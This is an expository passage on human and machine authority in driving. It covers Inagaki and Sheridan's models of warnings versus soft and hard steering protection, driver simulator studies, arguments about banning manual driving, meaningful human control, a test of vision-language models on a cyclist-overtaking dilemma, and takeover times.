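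The formulas differ only in the driver's response. Since no probability is greater than 1, automatic braking always does at least as well as a warning, and it does better whenever some drivers ignore the warning or react too late.

False alarms are equally common under both designs. When the situation is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, the machine intervenes with probability P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA). A needless warning annoys drivers and makes them trust the system less, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, as with the steel plate and the van.

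One remedy is for the machine to wait and collect more information before it classifies the situation. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a later warning is less useful because the driver has less time to respond. Automatic braking doesn't have to leave time for a human reaction, so it can start later and on better evidence.

### When the driver steers into danger

In the second case, the driver starts moving into the next lane without noticing a faster car coming from behind. Machine authority is harder to justify here, because the machine would have to stop something the driver is trying to do.

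The machine reverses the order of its checks. It first infers that the driver is about to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. A now means that the driver is starting a lane change, and U means that the change is unsafe. If the machine detects both, it can give a warning, stiffen the wheel (soft protection) or ignore the driver's steering (hard protection).

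Inagaki and Sheridan give formulas but no numbers. The values below are purely illustrative:

- *d* = P("A" | A) = 0.9, the probability of detecting the manoeuvre;
- *r* = P("U" | U) = 0.95, the probability of recognising danger;
- *f* = P("U" | S) = 0.02, the probability of a false alarm;
- *w* = P(BO | warning) = 0.6, the probability that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre after a warning;
- *s* = P(BO | soft protection) = 0.8, the probability that the driver breaks it off when the wheel stiffens.

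| Design | Probability of preventing a crash | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | *d* × *r* × *w* | 0.513 |
| Soft protection | *d* × *r* × *s* | 0.684 |
| Hard protection | *d* × *r* | 0.855 |

Hard protection performs best because it does not depend on the driver's response. It still misses about one dangerous lane change in seven, since the machine sometimes fails to detect the manoeuvre or the danger.

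All three designs interfere with a safe lane change with the same probability, *d* × *f*, or 0.018. When this happens, a warning irritates the driver, soft protection requires a harder push, and hard protection prevents the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan think *f* would be difficult to reduce because engineers prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and because no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and sense of risk.

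The machine may also wrongly infer that a driver is about to change lanes. Either kind of protection, a stiff wheel or an unresponsive one, can then be less intrusive than a warning, because the driver will hear a needless warning but won't notice the wheel unless they try to turn it.

### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

The model treats dangerous and safe lane changes separately and does not account for how common each kind is. This matters because even a small error rate produces many errors over a very large number of safe lane changes.

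Suppose one attempted lane change in 1,000 is dangerous, and every dangerous attempt ends in a crash unless something stops it. Of 100,000 attempts, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe.

| Design | Crashes prevented | Safe lane changes affected | Effect on those drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 51 | about 1,800 | Needless warning |
| Soft protection | 68 | about 1,800 | Stiffer wheel |
| Hard protection | 86 | about 1,800 | Blocked manoeuvre |

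Hard protection prevents about 17 more crashes than soft protection but wrongly blocks about 1,800 safe lane changes. It is therefore better only if a crash is more than about 105 times as bad as a wrongly blocked lane change. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, there are about 21 wrong interventions for every right one.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are dangerous, *C* the harm of a crash and *B* the harm of wrongly blocking a safe manoeuvre. Assume that soft protection costs nothing when it is wrong. Compared with soft protection, hard protection saves the crashes that determined drivers would have caused by pushing through, which are worth *p* × *d* × *r* × (1 − *s*) × *C* per attempt. It costs (1 − *p*) × *d* × *f* × *B*. Hard protection is therefore better when

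*C*/*B* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × *f*/[*r*(1 − *s*)].

The illustrative values give a threshold of 999 × 0.02/0.19, or about 105. The detection rate *d* cancels out, so getting better at spotting lane changes does not affect the choice between hard and soft protection. Reducing the false alarm rate *f* from 0.02 to 0.002 lowers the threshold to about 11. If only one attempt in 10,000 is dangerous, with *f* still at 0.02, the threshold rises to about 1,050. If only half of drivers give way to a stiff wheel, it falls to about 42, which makes hard protection more attractive.

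A threshold of 105 is fairly easy to meet if a blocked lane change means only a few seconds behind a slow lorry, because almost any injury is more than 105 times as bad as that. The driver also bears most of the delay, while a crash can kill somebody in another car. On these numbers, a right to push through the machine's resistance seems to risk serious harm to save a little time.

However, the advantage disappears if more than about one wrongly blocked manoeuvre in 105 causes a crash. Inagaki (2018) gives an example. A fuel tanker directly ahead brakes so suddenly that the driver cannot stop in time and instinctively swerves towards the next lane, where another car is approaching from behind. Hard protection locks the wheel or keeps the car going straight towards the tanker. The astonished driver turns the wheel harder, and the car may still hit the tanker. Soft protection would make the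 swerve take more effort but still allow it.

The machine in this example is right that the approaching car makes the lane change dangerous, but changing lanes may still be the best choice available. The model cannot represent such a case, because it classifies a lane change as safe or unsafe without considering what will happen if the driver stays in lane. Soft protection also does a little harm when it is wrong, since fighting a stiff wheel takes effort and time. Including that harm in the model would lower the threshold for hard protection.

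### What drivers accept

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared a warning, machine intervention, and no support in a moving-base driving simulator. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) had already described what appears to be the same experiment and published its crash counts.

Ten students aged 21 to 24, all regular drivers, drove around a simulated ring motorway at about 80 km/h. Every three seconds a voice asked them to add two single-digit numbers, which was meant to reduce their awareness of the traffic. Lane closures created two kinds of conflict. In one, the driver had to leave a closed lane while a faster car was hidden in the blind spot. In the other, a faster car cut in ahead and braked hard. Each student faced each conflict twice under every form of support.

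| Conflict | Crashes without support | Crashes with a warning | Crashes when the machine acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver changes lanes into the path of a faster car | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 (hard protection) |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 (automatic braking) |

After the drives, the students rated each system on a ten-point scale. When a car cut in, they accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning. In the lane-change conflict, they considered the warning and hard protection similarly effective, but found hard protection significantly less acceptable (*p* = 0.018). Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning was preferable for the lane change and automatic braking for the car that cut in.

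Inagaki and Sheridan later suggested a general explanation. People may accept a machine that takes authority to do what they could not or failed to do, but be reluctant to accept one that forbids what they want to do. The distinction is plausible and useful for design, though the evidence for it here comes from ten students. The students all drove without support first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement.

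The resistance may have been as much to surprise as to the machine's authority. Inagaki and colleagues found that participants accepted machine-initiated intervention as long as it could not cause "automation surprises", in which the machine does something its user did not expect. In a later simulator comparison of all three designs, hard protection prevented more collisions than the other two, and drivers accepted it as readily as soft protection.

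Soft protection is an obvious compromise, since it lets the machine intervene but leaves the final decision to the driver. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared it with a warning in another simulator experiment. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* gives the crash counts for four lane-change situations. In the worst situation, drivers crashed in all ten runs without support, in four with a warning and in none with soft protection. Across all four situations, there were 18 crashes in 40 runs without support, 4 with a warning and 2 with soft protection.

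Itoh thinks that in the two remaining crashes, the driver felt the wheel stiffen but misunderstood why. One car was in the blind spot and another was visible in the mirror, and the driver apparently thought the wheel was resisting because of the visible car. A driver who can see that the visible car is far enough away has what looks like a good reason to push through the resistance. The machine was right to resist, but the driver had the final decision and the stiff wheel could not indicate which car was the problem.

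### How far the model can be trusted

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the machine's errors in reading the traffic are statistically independent of its errors in reading the driver, so they multiply the probabilities. In a real car, a shared computer fault or power failure could affect both readings.

Dependence between the two detections makes little difference to preventing crashes. If the machine detects the manoeuvre in 90% of cases and the danger in 95%, it detects both in between 85% and 90% of cases. The model's figure of 85.5% is near the bottom of that range, so dependence would, if anything, slightly improve hard protection's result.

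The independence assumption matters much more for false interventions. Suppose the machine wrongly infers a lane change 5% of the time and wrongly detects danger 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, they occur together in 0.1% of cases, which Inagaki and Sheridan would treat as negligible. If the second error occurs only when the first does, they occur together in 2% of cases, twenty times as often. A driver who is not steering may still not notice a silent intervention, but a system that sounds an alert would quickly become a nuisance.

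The model also assumes that the machine reliably carries out its decisions. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, the simulated systems made no mistakes in reading the traffic or the driver. With perfect readings, the formula predicts that hard protection will prevent every crash, but drivers in the 2006 report crashed in 3 of 20 runs with it. This result does not fit well with the later description of hard protection as better than a warning at preventing accidents. The difference between one crash and three could easily be chance, but the result is a reminder that a machine can decide to keep a car in its lane and still fail to do so.

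The case for machine authority does not require perfect execution. If hard protection works with probability *e* when the machine triggers it, it prevents *d* × *r* × *e* of the crashes. With the illustrative values, it still prevents more crashes than a warning that always sounds if *e* is above 0.6. A steering system that acts without being triggered would be more worrying, but the model does not include this failure.

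Perhaps the least realistic simplification is that drivers respond to the machine in a fixed way. Itoh describes experiments in which an early collision warning reduced rear-end crashes under the hardest braking from 10 in 200 runs to none. But some drivers apparently came to brake when they heard the alarm instead of when the situation looked dangerous. In related work, drivers with early alarms braked significantly late when the system failed to warn them. With 21 false interventions for every correct one, drivers might also learn to push through a stiff wheel automatically, which would reduce *s*. That would favour hard protection, although reducing false interventions would be the better remedy.

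Japan's regulators were so concerned about drivers relying on automatic braking that they prohibited systems designed to avoid a crash and allowed only those designed to reduce the damage, as Inagaki (2011) explains in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*. Inagaki doubted that drivers would come to rely on emergency braking. Drivers use cruise control every day, and relying on it has benefits, such as a chance to relax. They hardly ever see emergency braking work, and relying on it would free only a few seconds of their attention at the risk of their lives.

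If Inagaki is right, a machine can safely have authority in rare emergencies even if constant automation makes drivers careless. Regulators have since moved towards his position with the UN and American rules on emergency braking.

### Should people stop driving?

Emergency braking and lane protection take authority from the driver for a few seconds. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue for taking it away permanently. They hold that selling driverless cars is unethical while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should become illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties.

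The argument starts from the idea that people may have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others without consent. Society tolerates the dangers of ordinary driving because people need to travel, but it does not tolerate drunk driving, which adds danger without making the journey more useful. If a machine can make the same journey more safely, a sober person who takes the wheel becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because they also add unnecessary danger.

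Sparrow and Howard expect the law to follow in one of two ways. A person injured by a human driver might sue the driver, arguing that it was negligent to take the wheel when the car could have driven itself more safely. Or somebody might sue the manufacturer for selling a car with manual controls, arguing that the resulting deaths were foreseeable. If that suit succeeded, the law would treat the manual override, which others regard as a safeguard, as a design defect.

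The comparison with drunk driving is persuasive only if the difference in risk is large. If driverless cars crashed one-fifth as often as sober drivers, a person who chose to drive would be five times as likely to crash, and a ban on human driving would be easy to defend. It would be odd to treat sober drivers like drunk ones if driverless cars were only 5% safer.

It also matters which drivers the machine is safer than. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. They think a utilitarian should still support introducing it at once, whereas a Kantian might object to exposing careful drivers to extra risk for the benefit of others. They expect the problem to be short-lived, because a machine that is safer than the average driver should soon be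 safer than the best.

Even a utilitarian has reason to hesitate over a general ban on human driving. Suppose 100 drivers cause 100 crashes, and the worst ten cause 60 of them. A machine that averages 0.8 crashes per car is safer than the average driver. Replacing all 100 drivers would reduce the total to 80, but replacing only the worst ten would reduce it to 48. A general ban is the better policy only if the machine also outperforms the careful majority, or if nobody can identify the dangerous drivers in advance.

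The strongest argument for a general ban on human driving is that human drivers also make driverless cars less safe. Sparrow and Howard note that people are difficult for machines to predict, and may learn to cut in front of cars they know will always give way. An all-machine fleet would avoid both problems. But most cars last many years and some owners are attached to them, so Sparrow and Howard think governments are more likely to start by requiring new cars to have no manual option, or by forbidding people to drive manually when the car could drive itself.

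Bhargava and Berkey (2024) argue similarly in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. Under plausible conditions, they say, driving an ordinary car would be impermissible for the same reason that driving drunk is, and a ban on making, selling and buying new ordinary cars would be justified. They compare this to compulsory vaccination. Germany's Ethics Commission, which had used the same comparison for a narrower purpose, rejected the idea that safety alone could justify making automation compulsory.

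Opponents of a ban on manual driving often appeal to a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may forbid an activity only if it violates somebody's rights. They accept that allowing it would add some risk, but argue that people routinely impose small, unnecessary risks on one another. Driving for pleasure, for example, endangers others, but few people think it violates anyone's rights.

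Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risks of traffic are not negligible, and that people do not accept such risks without compensation. At present, other road users are arguably compensated by being able to drive too. If machines provided the same mobility more safely, these road users would get nothing in return for the extra risk of manual driving. Müller and Gogoll therefore support a ban on manual driving in regular traffic, although they also look for an arrangement that would satisfy people who love to drive.

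Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tries to derive a right to drive from less controversial rights, such as freedom of movement, and finds that the attempt fails. That is unsurprising, since a passenger in a driverless car can move about just as freely. But after considering paternalism and the harm that manual driving does to others, Kranak finds that the right can be justified by its consequences. The case for letting people drive would then depend on how much they value driving and how much danger it causes, and it would weaken as machines improved.

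Sparrow and Howard consider why the public has never demanded speed limiters, which would also save many lives. They answer that a speed limiter takes something away from drivers, whereas a self-driving car frees them from a chore. This is true for people who dislike driving. For people who enjoy it, a ban on human driving would be a clear example of a machine stopping them from doing what they want, which is the kind of authority that the students in the simulator resisted.

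The arguments for a ban also tend to compare a person driving alone with a machine driving alone, and leave out a person whose car can stop them from making the worst mistakes. If hard protection and automatic braking removed most of the danger that human drivers pose to others, a ban on human driving would add much less benefit. A ban also wouldn't settle who has the final decision in an emergency. Müller and Gogoll deliberately set aside whether the occupants of a fully automated car should always be able to take control in an emergency, and someone can consistently support both a ban on routine manual driving and a right to swerve away from the tanker.

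## The case for deciding in advance

The arguments for human and for machine authority both concern which of the two should prevail in a moment of danger. On a third view, people can control a machine by deciding beforehand what it is for, how it must behave and where it may operate. Nobody then needs to intervene at the last moment, provided that the machine's behaviour follows from those people's reasons and somebody who understands the machine is responsible for the results.

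This is usually called meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a "human in the loop" might only push a button when a light came on. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, involving a person guarantees little if the machine works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the idea into a philosophical theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

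### Tracking and tracing

The theory starts from work on moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a person in need of help outside, but cannot go out, has a process that does not respond well enough to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements to the machines through which people act:

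- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them, however many layers of technology lie between people and the outcome.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects.

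Suppose a driverless car stops for a child who has run into the road, without anyone on board doing anything. The car tracks the relevant human reason, protecting the child, if it would also have behaved correctly had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The car should also stop for a child in a Halloween costume or one far from any crossing, and should not brake hard for a plastic bag. Its behaviour should change with people's reasons too. For example, it should slow down near playgrounds if legislators decide that cars must pass them at walking pace.

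The stop satisfies tracing if, for example, a safety engineer at the manufacturer knows how well the car detects children at dusk, approved its use at that hour, and accepts that parents may blame the engineer if it fails.

A system can have a good record and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by looking for snow in the background. A car could similarly learn to stop for children because most of those in its training data were on zebra crossings. It might pass many tests and then hit a child who ran out between parked cars. If the safety engineer knew about this flaw and approved the car anyway, the car would meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition.

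A car can also meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Imagine one that responds well to children in all the places where people currently use it. Its engineers know it performs badly in snow, but assume the owners are responsible for deciding when to use it. The owners accept that responsibility, but believe the car can cope with any weather. Nobody both understands the car's limits and expects to answer for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and say it leaves a responsibility gap even if nobody intends misuse.

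Tracing responsibility for a crash can lead back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly when the crash happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Pilots who rely on a collision-avoidance system should likewise check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers should make that check possible. Car owners have far less training than pilots, so more of this responsibility presumably falls on the designers.

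A system can meet both conditions and still be bad or badly used, because the theory can establish only that someone is in charge of it. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it.

Changes outside the machine can also improve human control. A car that cannot safely interact with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane. Training and licensing can help too, by ensuring that drivers are able and motivated to do the tasks the system leaves to them.

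### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking requires human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should obey all traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but perhaps not a driver's idiosyncratic reading of them.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness*, arranged reasons by their distance from the act. The intention to brake is close to the car's movement, a plan to overtake is further away, a plan to get home is further still, and traffic laws and moral values are the most distant. The people involved also range from the driver at the near end to engineers and policymakers at the far end. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) gives an example from the near end: if the driver wants a smooth lane change,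 the system should make one that the driver considers smooth.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains a theory in which control depends mainly on how well a system's behaviour matches its controllers' reasons and changes with them. A legislator whose speed limit a car always obeys can therefore have more control over its speed than the person in the driver's seat. Engineers, by contrast, traditionally identify the controller as whoever causes the machine's movements.

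Near and distant reasons often conflict, as when a passenger who is late wants to go faster than the law allows. According to *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would have the system follow the nearest reasons unless more distant values override them. This rule gives passengers some freedom within limits set by society, but it does not settle when a distant value should prevail.

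### What experts want a car to consider

Suryana and colleagues asked 18 specialists in automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry, what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reason, including safety, obeying the law, efficiency, comfort, fairness and the environment. They focused on reasons that justify an action, not those that merely motivate somebody, a distinction they take from Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022).

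The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger had an important meeting. Double yellow lines prohibited overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty. Only one expert, a specialist in automated vehicle law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. The researchers cite six who thought it should overtake. Nearly all the experts put safety first, but most thought the car should obey the law only if this didn't conflict with more practical concerns.

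This differs considerably from the view that a car should always obey every traffic rule. The experts also drew opposite conclusions from the concern for safety. One thought it required the car to stay behind the cyclist, while another thought it safer to overtake and keep the traffic moving. So two engineers could build cars that behave differently in this situation, and both could claim to be tracking the human concern for safety.

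Five experts expected the driver to take control and overtake. If they are right, drivers will override a rule they find unreasonable and make the last-moment decision that programming in advance was supposed to make unnecessary.

The sample was small. The questions analysed mostly asked the experts to predict what would happen, so the preferences came from those who volunteered them.

### Testing whether a driving model responds to reasons

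In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) used the cyclist problem to test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. They gave GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions a simulated scene with no oncoming traffic and asked whether the car should overtake. Some prompts included the thirteen kinds of reason, with instructions to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest. They ran each combination of model and prompt 30 times.

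No model ever chose to overtake without the reasons. When given them, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, the middle-sized model in 15 and the smallest in none. When the prompt also told the models to reason step by step, the figures rose to 30, 28 and 8. The list of reasons clearly affected the answers, but the models may have either weighed the reasons or taken the list's length as a hint that breaking the rule was acceptable. The researchers accept that their method cannot show how a model uses the reasons internally.

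They then added an oncoming car and varied five conditions, running each of the 120 combinations 30 times. In every run, they gave GPT-4.1 the list of reasons and instructed it to compare the two options before choosing. The table shows the predicted effect of changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 1.7 seconds to collision with the oncoming car, 12 seconds spent behind the cyclist, nobody waiting behind, no hurry, explanation of any length | 12.4% |
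| 8.5 seconds to collision | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds spent behind the cyclist | 11.9% (no significant effect) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded sensibly to the time available, but a passenger's hurry made it less likely to overtake, which the researchers had not expected. More worryingly, the length of the model's explanation had the largest effect of the five factors in the statistical analysis, although it has no bearing on whether overtaking is right. A system that tracked human reasons would ignore length, just as a good wolf classifier would ignore snow in the background.

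An earlier check had shown the same problem. With the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 93% of runs when there was no limit on the length of its explanation, and in none when the explanation had to be short. Suryana and colleagues count the 93% as agreement with the experts, but the experts had judged a road with an empty opposite lane. The long answers also took almost 20 seconds on average, so the oncoming car would have arrived before the model produced a decision.

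The researchers left out newer models because of access and cost, and GPT-4.1 is now well out of date. Their method is more useful than the percentages. They changed one consideration at a time and checked whether the decision changed as it should, which is close to what Nozick's test requires.

### Feeling in control and being in control

A driver's sense of control is easier to measure than control itself. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each driver completed one manual drive, then four with shared steering and four with traded control. Under traded control, the automation began to take over again about a second after the driver let go of the wheel. In every automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only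 the driver could prevent a crash.

Drivers reacted faster with shared steering, by 1.33 standard deviations, left a longer minimum time to collision, and needed less force. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers used different signals to detect the driver's response in the two modes. In the exploratory analysis, drivers reported more control with shared steering.

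The researchers had predicted fifteen links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings after each drive, but confirmed only one. Drivers who had to work harder against the steering wheel were less likely to feel that the car understood their intentions. In fact, the car followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to the driver. Drivers who reacted later also tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers warn that feeling in control does not prove that a driver is in control.

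The doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) goes beyond measurement and proposes a supervisory layer that assesses a car's possible paths against human reasons. The layer works alongside the existing planning software, so engineers would not need to design a new controller. Suryana finds that driving data can reveal some aspects of tracking, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. This is to be expected, because tracing concerns what people know and accept, which the car's movements do not record. In one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever describe a system as "fully under meaningful human control".

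### Ethics settings for unavoidable crashes

Owners could also make some decisions in advance. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a control that would let the user choose whose safety the car favours when it cannot avoid harming somebody. At one end, the car would favour other people over its occupants, and at the other it would favour its occupants. In the middle, it would treat everyone's life as equally important. The manufacturer would have to provide the control and make sure the car followed the setting.

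Jason Millar (2015) had already argued for user choice in *Technology as Moral Proxy*. In Millar's example, a car is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls into its path. It can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Millar argues that a designer who settles this question is being paternalistic, like a doctor who makes an important decision about a patient's life without asking. A medical device can act as a patient's "moral proxy" by carrying out a moral choice on the patient's behalf, and a car can do the same for its occupant.

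Millar's comparison, like the Ethics Commission's comparison between a tired driver and a patient who refuses medicine, works best when the user is the only person at risk. It can support a right to sacrifice oneself, but it gives much less support to a right to sacrifice somebody else.

Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argue that letting people choose their own car's ethics setting would also be bad for those people. They recommend one compulsory setting that minimises harm to everyone in traffic. Without it, they expect a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for everyone.

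In an invented example, two owners, A and B, use the same roads. If both cars minimise total harm, each owner has a yearly risk of 4 in a million of dying in an unavoidable crash. Setting a car to protect its occupants reduces its owner's risk by 1 in a million but increases the other owner's risk by 3 in a million.

| Yearly risk of death, per million | B minimises total harm | B protects occupants |
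|---|---|---|
| A minimises total harm | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 7, B: 3 |
| A protects occupants | A: 3, B: 7 | A: 6, B: 6 |

Whatever B does, A is safer with a car that protects its occupants. It lowers A's risk from 4 to 3 if B doesn't choose such a car, and from 7 to 6 if B does. The same is true for B, so both choose protection and end up with a risk of 6, although each would have had a risk of 4 if neither had chosen it.

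This does not depend on the exact numbers. The two settings differ only in crashes where protecting the occupants would do more harm than good overall, so every owner who chooses protection adds more risk for others than they avoid themselves. A promise to choose the other setting would not help, since each owner would still gain by breaking it, whereas a compulsory setting leaves them no way to do so.

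The example assumes that A and B are equally exposed to each other's cars. Someone who walks everywhere would gain even more from a compulsory setting. An owner who is rarely at risk from other people's cars might be safer if everyone chose protection, and would need a different reason, such as fairness, to support the rule.

A compulsory setting could also put people off buying the cars. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Liu and Liu that participants preferred cars that protect their occupants above all else. Suppose an automated car reduces its owner's total risk of death by 40 in a million compared with driving manually, and the compulsory setting reduces it by a further 2. The rule would then cause more deaths than it prevented if it deterred more than about one buyer in twenty. Gogoll and Müller's argument shows which setting people should want everyone to have, but a government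 would also need to know how many people would refuse to buy a car because of it.

Governments might also disagree about what to require, since the Moral Machine project, which surveyed public attitudes to such dilemmas, found large cultural differences. Germany's Ethics Commission thought that genuine choices between one life and another could not be standardised in advance, but was willing to accept programming that reduces the number of injuries. Critics doubt that the dilemmas deserve so much attention, because they will rarely occur. Decisions about how long to follow a cyclist or how much room to leave are far more common, and they also distribute risk between the occupants and other people.

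### Can people control a car this way?

A familiar objection to deciding in advance is that people write rules for typical situations, and the next situation may be different, as with the car behind the cyclist. Supporters can reply that tracking requires a system to respond to the circumstances, so a car that rigidly follows an unsuitable rule does not meet the theory's requirements.

The reply is sound, but the necessary flexibility may weaken tracing. If a car has separate modules for perception, planning and control, engineers can examine the intermediate steps of a decision. Suryana and colleagues note that end-to-end models, which go directly from images to a decision, do not expose such steps. If those models cope better with unusual situations, the cars that are best at tracking may be the ones people understand least.

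Another objection is that the theory uses the word "control" so broadly that it covers cases where nobody is exercising any. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes control as often implicit or chain-like, with the will of designers, legislators or other decision-makers behind the system. But a legislator who voted for a traffic law ten years ago is not controlling a car's brakes today in any ordinary sense. Nor do people control a machine just because it behaves as they wish, any more than a taxi passenger controls the taxi because the driver happens to prefer the same route.

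Tracking rules out coincidence, because the car's behaviour must change if the relevant reasons change. A passenger who asks for a different route and gets it has some control over the taxi. But a change in the law may not affect a driverless car until the manufacturer updates its software, and until then its behaviour reflects reasons that people have already rejected.

Tracing is also fairly easy to satisfy formally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent harm, but their condition only requires somebody to be in a position to understand the system and their own accountability. A company could meet it by appointing a well-informed safety officer who has no power to stop a dangerous car from going on sale. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, whose work supplied the framework for the simulator study, rule this out by requiring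 people to have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.

The most practical worry is that manufacturers will make nearly all the decisions. A system can satisfy tracking by following its designers' reasons, even if it does not always follow its user's. In the expert interviews, designers had a role at every level, from moral principles to split-second control. An ethical knob would not remove their influence, because the company would still decide what each setting meant in practice.

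Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that which reasons are relevant is a moral question, and their theory does not leave it to manufacturers. A legislature could answer it by imposing Gogoll and Müller's compulsory setting. But regulators would have to check that cars followed the setting. A model whose decision to overtake depends on the length of its explanation would be very hard to approve based on a few successful tests.

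## Can a person take over in time?

Rules made in advance can return the final decision to a person in the car. Most current rules for automated driving do this in some form, but the person needs time to make the decision.

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres every second. With firm braking of 8 m/s² on a dry road, it needs about 48 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before braking starts. The total distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. The delays in the table are illustrative.

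| Who brakes | Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.2 s | 6 m | 54 m |
| Driver who is watching the road | 1.5 s | 42 m | 90 m |
| Person who has to re-engage first | 5 s | 139 m | 187 m |

The alert driver is still doing about 87 km/h at the point where the machine has stopped the car, and the third person reaches the alert driver's stopping point without having touched the brake.

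By the same formula, if an obstacle comes into view *D* metres ahead, a person must start braking within (*D* − 48)/27.8 seconds to stop before it, which is 1.9 seconds at 100 metres and 5.5 seconds at 200. Someone who looks up from a message with 100 metres to go will probably not stop in time, however good their judgement is. They might be able to swerve instead, which can take less room, but they would need to know what is in the next lane.

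### From the request to stable control

A takeover has several steps, and a person can complete some of them while failing at others:

1. The car issues a takeover request, and the person notices it.
2. The person's eyes return to the road.
3. Hands and feet return to the controls, perhaps after putting down a phone.
4. The person works out what is happening: where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the car wants help.
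5. The person chooses what to do.
6. The person carries out the choice and gets the car under stable control.

The last step, steadying the steering, takes longest. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to do this after the automation switched off. A driver can therefore be legally in control of a car for more than half a minute while still getting used to driving it.

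The fourth step is the most likely to fail unnoticed. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the drivers had to intervene. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking straight at it. Neither reminders to watch the road nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this. Those who crashed had seen the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

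A camera in the cabin can track where a driver is looking, and a sensor in the steering wheel can detect whether the driver's hands are on it. Both would have classified those 21 drivers as attentive.

### How long people take

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, is the largest collection of results. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

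The practice effect matters because most participants in these experiments know that the automation will hand over control at some point, while a commuter who has not had a takeover request for three months may be much slower to respond.

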